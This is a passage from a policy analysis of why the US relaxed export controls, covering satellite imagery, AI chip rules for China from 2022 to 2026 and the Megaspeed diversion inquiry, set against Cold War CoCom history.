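The restrictions did not stop the supply of images. Europe's Airbus kept selling pictures of the war, and a Chinese company, MizarVision, published images of American forces. Iran also had its own sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. A former head of the US Office of Space Commerce said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi's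 *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

This supports the reasoning behind the 2020 rule, but not completely, because occasional pictures from Airbus can't replace Planet's daily coverage. The restrictions may therefore have made it harder to follow moving forces. Sam Lair, a weapons researcher, argued that a two-week delay would have been enough to prevent such tracking, and suspected that officials wanted to hide embarrassing images. A longer delay could still help protect fixed sites or conceal which attacks had succeeded, but Iran released its own satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on bases and other sites.

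Journalists and aid groups lost more. Satellite images had helped reporters show that the United States was probably responsible for a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. Without Planet's recent images, *The Washington Post* assessed damage to American bases using Iran's images, which it checked against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. It found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites.

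SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet restored some access in July, but restrictions remained in November, including on images of Gaza and southern Lebanon. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that the European Union also confirmed limits on its own satellite images that month, after an investigation found a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank. The US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. Such a plan could give officials more influence over companies that the 2020 rule exempts from shutter control.

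## AI chips: the loosening of 2025 and the tightening of November 2026

The 2020 rule on satellite images requires officials to check what foreign companies sell before lifting a restriction. The US government published no comparable check when it began loosening its controls on AI chips in 2025. That May it abandoned a worldwide licensing scheme shortly before companies had to comply. It then let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume selling its H20 chip to China, and in December it agreed to let the company sell the much faster H200 there. Very few H200s had reached China when the government tightened the rules again in November 2026, during an inquiry into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.

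### The first controls and the measure behind them

Companies train and run AI models on chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and they usually link thousands of these chips. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the fastest of these chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

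BIS now calls the score total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, which gives the same score. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives the same figure for the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip with the same processing speed but slower memory. Like the old MTOPS rating, TPP measures potential speed and does not account for how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory.

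Nvidia soon got round the 2022 rule by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best products but exchanged data more slowly. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of these controls by the think tank CSIS, argues that BIS relied too heavily on the speed of data exchange, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. It also argues that BIS underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips, much as buyers had once clustered ordinary computers.

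The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023. It required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips that packed a lot of processing power into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of about 2,370 was just below 2,400, where one of the lighter restrictions began, but it had fast memory, which often matters more than processing speed for running a trained model.

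| Chip | Approximate TPP | Approximate memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader set of controls, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Close allies would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. The rule also created the first control on AI model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

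BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS itself complained of the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations, but did not argue that chips in those countries had become less dangerous. Because the rule had never restricted anyone, the decision mainly prevented access from becoming harder.

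The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts that only codified earlier BIS guidance. Announcing that a rule won't be enforced is quicker than repealing it, but exporters then have to guess how much of the old law still applies.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

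The government did not publish a new assessment of the H20 between April and July, so a lower estimate of the danger is a poor explanation for the loosening. The trade deal is a better explanation, though it does not fit neatly under any of the five drivers. China gained a concession on chips in return for one on magnets, regardless of whether the chip had become safer or easier to get elsewhere. Chinese regulators later questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

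### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remained off limits. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China, in shipments worth at least $160 million.

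The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Both limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which BIS named with the H200 as an example, and far below those for the B200. BIS did not explain how it chose them. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit two existing products, as they had done with the computer limits of 1999 to 2002.

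To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify |
|---|---|
| American supply | Sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them |
| Volume | The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be at most 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States |
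| Buyer | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check each shipment in the United States before export |

The volume cap counts all sales since a product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 400,000 to China. That would be about eight times the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-ranking country through 2027. The formula also discourages manufacturers from designing chips especially for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

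The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared, and can do so by testing a sample from each batch. This addresses one of the weaknesses CSIS found in the 2022 controls. Testing cannot show what a buyer does with the chips afterwards, so BIS depends on the buyer's screening procedures, a list of intended remote users and whatever checks it can make itself.

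The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them to the United States before sending them to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that this route let the government collect its 25% as a tariff. The US Constitution allows taxes on imports but forbids taxes on exports, which made the earlier 15% arrangement legally doubtful.

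The US government had not asked supercomputer or satellite companies for a share of their sales. The payment does not reduce the danger from a chip in China, and gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

### Huawei, Nvidia and the missing finding

In the preamble to the January rule, BIS justified the change only in general terms, as necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It made no finding that China could get comparable chips elsewhere, and it did not estimate what the Chinese military or intelligence services might do with the chips. BIS required new safeguards, such as physical security at the buyer's site and screening of remote users, to keep the chips away from prohibited users. It did not claim that the United States had become better able to withstand misuse.

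BIS came closest to discussing the danger when it explained the conditions, which were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The Commerce Department had also relied on staying ahead when GAO raised the subject of countermeasures to fast computers in 2000. The volume cap applies this idea by setting a limit of half of American sales, but BIS did not explain why that amount was safe.

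A clause in the controls on supercomputers and chip factories already allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign item performed the same function. BIS left this clause in place and added a separate one for chips like the H200. If officials had been confident that Chinese chips met the older clause's test, that clause would have covered at least some of the sales. But export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment, so officials may have had an analysis that they never published.

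Officials did discuss foreign competition, though not in the rule itself. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the White House had taken into account the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Officials reportedly thought it performed about as well as an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips, and expected Huawei to make several million Ascend chips in 2026. If they were right, withholding the H200 would have denied China little.

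But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether Huawei could make enough chips to count as foreign availability. The government has not published the evidence for such a large increase, and until it does, the case for foreign availability rests mainly on a system whose total output outsiders cannot check.

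Evidence of industry pressure is easier to find. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump shortly before the H20 decision in July 2025 and again days before the H200 announcement. Technopolis News described the H200 arrangement as brokered by the two men. After the policy changed, Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That account describes how officials carried out the policy but doesn't explain why Trump adopted it.

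Nvidia had to accept the payment, the volume cap and the testing, and it still could not sell Blackwell chips. The decision most likely resulted from Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's wish for a good relationship with China, with Huawei's progress making it easier to justify. Better defences played no visible part in the decision.

### Dependence or relief?

Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Developers write AI programs with software made for Nvidia's chips, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and customers who would help it find faults in its chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

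A second argument is that the controls no longer hold China back much. Chinese companies can buy Huawei's chips, use smuggled Nvidia ones or rent computing power abroad. On this view, the United States gives up sales for little gain in security. Lewis drew a similar lesson from controls on satellites in an essay on the H200.

Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the best-known of these companies, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so helps it build better models. It also warns that the policy makes the remaining controls harder to enforce.

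The two sides are partly talking about different periods. An H200 adds to a Chinese company's computing power as soon as the company installs it. Any benefit to the United States from Chinese dependence on American chips would come later, and only if China let that dependence continue. The Chinese government was already trying to end it, which weakens the case for selling. The effort that smugglers and Chinese companies put into getting American chips is also evidence against the claim that controls no longer have much effect. The opponents of selling have the better argument about the next few years, although long-lasting controls would probably give Chinese manufacturers a stronger reason to catch up.

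### How many H200s arrived

Six months after the January rule, the policy had made little difference to China's supply of chips. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

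China's own import limits are part of the explanation. In August its government approved the first deliveries to the large internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. This condition was awkward because BIS had kept its presumption of denying licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

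Kessler had expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, and two buyers with allowances of 100,000 each could have matched that. The allowances were therefore large enough to matter, although the deliveries were too small to. James also thought the chips had come too late for Nvidia, because Chinese manufacturers had taken over much of the market.

Both sides can find support in China's limits on foreign chips. Beijing evidently worries about depending on those chips, as supporters of the sales would predict. But because it rations them, Washington could not create that dependence simply by issuing licences. So few H200s arrived that the episode does not show how much a large supply would have strengthened Chinese AI companies.

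### The suspected diversion through Southeast Asia

While officials were clearing H200 sales, they were investigating whether more advanced chips had reached China without a licence. The inquiry centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, but sending the chips themselves to China without a licence was illegal, and investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting some there.

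According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), which carried the statement, also reported that Singapore had looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

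The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

Trump's remark suggests that diplomacy may have affected the enforcement of existing controls as well as the decisions to relax them. BIS had openly made a similar concession in November 2025, when it suspended for a year a new rule that also restricted companies owned by those already on its lists. A week before it tightened the chip rules in November 2026, it extended that suspension until January (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

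The public evidence of diversion remains incomplete. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted on 1 December that public records did not establish any illegal diversion to China. In a long interview with House investigators that day, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). His admission does not settle how many chips reached China, who sent them or whether anyone at Nvidia ignored a warning. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which could help answer the last question.

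### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new controls as the scandal grew, and they took effect on 19 November. Officials had been preparing them for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported in August that companies might see a draft as early as September, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the basic idea. It may also have changed who was in charge, because the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

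The main change concerned remote access. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that needed a licence to import them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over such rentals, but the Senate had not passed it by November.

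The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided the legal gap by regulating the chips instead of their rental. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies or to customers from other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre starts serving these customers after the chips arrive, its operator may need a licence. Operators already serving them had 90 days to get one.

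BIS set the limit at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 across all the chips. That is about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each or, according to TechPowerUp, about 330 B200s. The total includes chips in linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 500 H200s in each of two linked data centres. The old supercomputer limits had no such safeguard against clustering.

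For training an advanced model, 760 H200s are not many. If they ran 8-bit calculations at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, they would complete about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The limit is weaker for running trained models, because separate copies can run in unconnected data centres and a customer could rent a smaller number of chips from each of several operators. Splitting the training of one large model in this way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

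The limit is also far below what the government had been willing to license inside China. The 100,000 H200s that one buyer could reportedly import amount to about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the new limit. Officials could argue that they would know more about a licensed buyer than about an anonymous cloud customer, but it would be easier to cut off a customer in Malaysia than to recover a chip from China. The two policies seem to reflect different pressures more than a single estimate of the danger.

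BIS also described the danger more specifically than it had in January, warning that large amounts of computing power could support models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and designing weapons of mass destruction. Even so, it promised to review licence applications case by case, without presuming denial. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code.

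To address smuggling, the rule separately added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considered more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents do not need these licences if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local one, which may reduce the rule's effect on American sales.

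BIS used the same document to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule. This removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and the control on model weights, and restored the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one exemption for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. The repeal changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. But it left the United States without a specific export control on model weights, even though the package was meant to tighten access to chips.

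### Nvidia's withdrawal and the response in Congress

On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 to China. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the most advanced it could sell there under the January policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls.

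The government had not withdrawn the January policy. Nvidia chose to give up the sales, although it had campaigned for years to be allowed to make them. It had made few deliveries so far and its conduct was under investigation, so it had more to lose in Washington than it was likely to gain in China. AMD or a future Nvidia management could still apply for licences, unless the government changes the policy.

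Senators have proposed bills to tighten the controls by letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, making the Commerce Department track the chips after export, and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Two House Democrats have asked for records of Nvidia's contacts with the officials investigating Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

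Senators questioned Huang in public on 3 December, and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*, reported that some lawmakers want to take export controls away from Lutnick. That would be a milder step than the law Congress passed in 1998, which took satellites away from the Commerce Department altogether. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which will give them more power to demand documents about how the government made the H200 decision.

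## What drove relaxation across the cases

The table rates the published evidence for each driver. "Strong" means good evidence that the driver was at work before the change, "partial" means incomplete or disputed evidence, and "absent" means no evidence or evidence against it. Supercomputers and communications satellites each have two rows because the government loosened controls on them at different times and for different reasons.

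| Case | Industry pressure | Foreign availability | Uncontrollability | Risk reassessment | Defensive maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 1996 | Strong: companies had lobbied since 1992 | Absent: no tier 3 sales lost to foreign rivals | Partial: a study argued it without counting stray machines | Partial: the study covered only American military uses | Absent: no countermeasure on record |
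| Supercomputers, 1999–2006 | Strong: company letters came before two increases | Partial: rivals could use the same chips but made few sales | Strong: ordinary chips and clusters passed the limits | Absent: officials conceded important military uses | Absent: the Defense Department declined to study countermeasures |
| Encryption, 1998–2000 | Strong: a long campaign won over a majority of the House | Strong: more than 800 foreign products | Partial: free software was widespread but hard to use | Partial: officials saw more harm in weak encryption | Partial: promised surveillance tools did not yet exist |
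| Communications satellites, 1996 | Strong: makers lobbied and Clinton overruled the State Department | Absent: American companies built most of the world's satellites | Absent: satellites are few and easy to track | Absent: no new assessment on record | Absent: no new protection on record |
| Communications satellites, 2014 | Partial: lobbying failed until officials had assessed the risk | Partial: officials gave no figures for foreign sales | Absent: stray American parts were not the issue | Strong: a published assessment came first | Absent: no new protection on record |
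| GPS, 2000 | Partial: some companies profited from the errors | Partial: Russia's system was failing and Europe's was only planned | Strong: differential GPS removed the errors | Partial: enemy guided weapons had not spread as expected | Strong: the military had demonstrated regional jamming |
| Satellite imagery, 2014–2023 | Strong: companies asked for the 2014 change and reshaped the 2020 rule | Strong: foreign sales became the legal test | Absent: the government still licensed every satellite | Partial: intelligence agencies supported sharper images in 2014 | Absent: restrictions could end before any protection existed |
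| AI chips, 2025–26 | Strong: Nvidia's chief executive met Trump before both decisions | Partial: official estimates of Huawei's output conflicted | Absent: officials were prosecuting smugglers | Absent: no new assessment published | Absent: no new protection on record |

GPS is rated "strong" for uncontrollability only on a loose reading of the term. Nobody had to track goods, but a cheap workaround weakened the control much as hard-to-track goods would have.

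### Long-standing pressures and sudden decisions

Industry pressure is the only driver with some support in every row, but this is weak evidence that it influenced decisions. Companies complain about most controls that reduce their sales, so complaints would appear in every row even if officials had ignored them. Satellite makers lobbied for more than a decade after 1999 before Congress acted, and software companies had wanted to export strong encryption since at least 1993.

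Foreign availability could also exist for years without leading governments to relax controls. The limit on images of Israel stayed at 2 metres long after foreign companies were selling sharper ones. Alter (2025) notes in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* that arguments about ample foreign supply had been part of the American debate since the 1970s, when Japan became a major exporter of technology.

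These pressures were often present for years, so they alone can't explain why governments acted when they did. In several cases, an event made further delay damaging. Apple's new processor brought home computers under rules meant for supercomputers. In 1999 a House vote on encryption was approaching, and in 2000 European governments were deciding whether to build Galileo. In 2025 China was restricting exports of rare-earth magnets.

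The attitude of the security agencies also mattered, and relaxations may have lasted longer when those agencies supported them. The Defense Department helped write the 1999 encryption policy, recommended ending the GPS errors in 2000, and worked on the 2012 satellite assessment. None of those three relaxations has been substantially reversed. Clinton overruled the State Department on satellites in 1996, and Congress undid the decision within three years. The pattern has at least one exception. The Defense Department supported the 1996 computer limits, but Congress still tightened the rules in 1997.

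Alter credits Defense Secretary Robert Gates in particular, whose open support for reform made it harder for sceptics in Congress to resist. Alter places this in the 1990s, but Gates ran the department from 2006 to 2011, so his support helps to explain the satellite reform but not the easing of computer limits.

### The coalition that wanted to "run faster"

The political scientist Hugo Meijer gives the fullest explanation of why some security officials favoured relaxation in *Trading with the enemy* (2016). He studied American controls on exports to China since 1979, using 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables.

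Meijer describes two camps. The "Control Hawks", mostly in Congress and among career and former Pentagon officials, wanted to keep strict limits. The "run faster" coalition opposed them. According to Kastner's (2016) review of Meijer's book in *The China Quarterly*, this coalition absorbed an older pro-trade lobby in the 1990s and added officials and analysts who thought strict controls harmed American security.

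They argued that the armed forces increasingly relied on technology that companies had developed for civilian customers, and that those companies needed foreign sales to stay ahead of their rivals. If other countries would sell to China anyway, American controls would shift revenue to foreign companies and eventually leave the American military with weaker suppliers. They concluded that the United States would gain more by out-innovating China than by trying to hold it back.

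Encryption fits this account well because the Defense Department depended on commercial products. The Commerce Department's view that staying ahead was the best answer to foreign supercomputers fits it too. The account also explains why defence officials, who had no products to sell, sometimes agreed with the companies.

The coalition explanation is less convincing on timing, because the coalition already existed in the 1990s and still could not stop Congress from putting satellites back on the Munitions List. It also explains little about GPS, where the military wanted a substitute for the deliberate errors in the civilian signal and exports were a minor issue.

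It is also hard to separate the coalition's beliefs from its members' interests. Meijer found that business was "pressing in the same direction" mostly for economic reasons. Alter objects that treating supporters of trade as mainly seeking profit adopts the hawks' view of them, since many advocates of détente in the 1970s thought more trade would itself improve security. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, Phenomenal World's review of a history by Daniels and Krige, describes how American policy in the 1980s prioritized market share in the hope that private profits would support innovation. When officials believe this, a company's request to sell more is also an argument about security, so the table's columns for industry pressure and risk reassessment overlap.

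Meijer also argues that the United States has lost much of its ability to keep military technology from China. Meijer's *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (2016), a summary of the book, gives four causes:

- the weakening of international export control bodies
- the worldwide spread of commercial technology
- China's own growing capabilities
- pressure at home from companies that trade with China

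Meijer calls the result the "hopelessness of containment", which now looks too strong. After 2022 the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese buyers made great efforts to get American chips. In an earlier paper, *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Meijer expected growing American interests in the Chinese market to press for looser controls. But the United States tightened its controls on chips in 2022, when the two economies were far more closely linked than in 1996. Economic ties may strengthen the case for looser controls, but fear of a rival can outweigh them.

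### CoCom, allies and bargains

The five drivers leave out the behaviour of allies, which receives more attention in histories of CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom. Lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce. The Soviet Union obtained many of the listed technologies anyway. Disputes over the rules damaged American alliances, even though CoCom's members shared an obvious enemy and traded little with it.

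Control lists grow partly because civilian industries support military ones, so officials can find a military reason to control almost anything. Presidents also add controls to punish a rival's behaviour, and politicians gain more by attacking a gap in the rules than by defending a sale. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, according to *The Economist*, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places".

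This helps explain some later relaxations. The 1999 satellite law and the AI Diffusion Rule both reached well beyond rival countries and drew complaints from allies, and the government eventually stopped controlling much of what they covered. The lesson does not apply to GPS or satellite imagery, where the controls were narrow and the government relaxed them for other reasons.

Allied suppliers can also weaken each other's restraint. Toshiba at first refused Soviet requests for its milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying they were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well". CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. According to Bown (2023), by the 1980s foreign companies were designing and making leading products outside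 the reach of American law.

Attempts by the United States to impose its rules on foreign companies sometimes backfired. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the order, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Resistance from allies explains his decision better than any of the five drivers.

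Bargaining with the rival country was another driver. Lind and Mastanduno report that during the Cold War some State Department officials wanted to ease controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control, and that officials in the Carter administration hoped to influence Soviet behaviour by varying what they allowed. This contradicts CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, which argues that governments historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips, and changed them only when the rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed.

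In 2018 President Trump lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, after a personal request from Xi Jinping. CSIS is right that the 2025 decision on the H20 chip was unusual, but mainly because officials openly linked it to a trade deal.

### Did controls create foreign competitors?

Lewis argues that the United States has repeatedly damaged its own industries by underestimating how quickly other countries could replace what it withheld. Besides satellites, encryption and computer chips, Lewis cites machine tools and military drones. After the Toshiba scandal, the United States tightened controls on machine tools, and American manufacturers went out of business. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed the cheaper Bayraktar.

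The drone example is fairly good evidence, at least for Turkey, because the American refusal came first and gave the Turkish government a clear reason to build its own drones. But Lewis also counts Israel among the competitors that American refusals created, and Israel was already building military drones in the 1970s.

The machine tool example is weaker. Bown reports that foreign companies, including Toshiba and Kongsberg, were often beating American ones before the scandal broke, so tighter controls may have worsened the American companies' decline but cannot have started it.

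The encryption case supports only half of the argument. Foreign companies gained business while the American limits were in force, but Lewis says American companies outcompeted them once the government lifted the limits, so the damage was not permanent. The satellite evidence is mixed. Lind and Mastanduno cite the steep fall in the American share of worldwide revenue, but the American share of commercial satellites launched to geostationary orbit fell much less.

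In response to arguments like these, CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* says that lost sales matter less than the position of American companies relative to foreign competitors. If foreign suppliers face the same restrictions, they cannot take the business that American companies give up, though the target country may still develop its own products. Suppliers that are free to sell can use the extra revenue to improve their products and compete elsewhere. By this reasoning, Lewis has a good case against controls that the United States imposes alone, but a weaker one against controls that the main suppliers share.

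That condition has become harder to meet. The German research institute SWP points out that the United States was the only maker of many of the most advanced technologies in the early Cold War and now has a monopoly on far fewer.

### The case that Cold War controls worked

Export controls can slow a rival down even when smuggling is widespread. Galeev and Sastry describe extensive smuggling under CoCom but conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Marks (2023) goes further, saying that export controls played a critical role in the Western victory. Marks illustrates this mainly with visitors to Russia after 1989, who found a society like the America of the early 1950s. The comparison shows how far behind the country was, but central planning could have caused most of the gap.

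Lind and Mastanduno collect more specific estimates. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

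The Defense Department later calculated from leaked KGB documents that Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of the lead in 1978, though the two may have measured different things. Both estimates came from a department that wanted strict controls, and they are better evidence that a delay existed than of how long it was.

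The Soviet economy also wasted much of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. Hanson described chemical plant managers who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. A country that needed so much help with imported equipment was unlikely to copy it quickly.

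The controls and these weaknesses probably reinforced each other, because an embargo made machines and spare parts scarcer and poor management made the shortage more harmful. Lind and Mastanduno think Soviet inefficiency mattered more than the controls, and they expect China to adapt much better because its companies have been good at absorbing foreign technology. Marks also doubts that the old approach will work as well against China.

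### Controls that lasted

The table's biggest weakness is that it includes only cases where controls were relaxed. It can show which drivers were present in those cases, but not how often the same drivers were present and controls stayed in place. Suppose 20 technologies had foreign suppliers and the government relaxed controls on five of them. Someone who studied only those five would find foreign availability every time and could easily mistake it for a sufficient cause.

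Technologies that governments kept under control for decades offer a partial check. One is uranium enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235, the type that can sustain a chain reaction. The same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Most modern plants use thousands of linked centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed.

This control has not prevented serious leaks. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. He used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporting countries had founded in 1975, adopted stricter conditions for enrichment exports in 2011. Leakage therefore does not always lead to relaxation, especially when the feared harm is a nuclear weapon.

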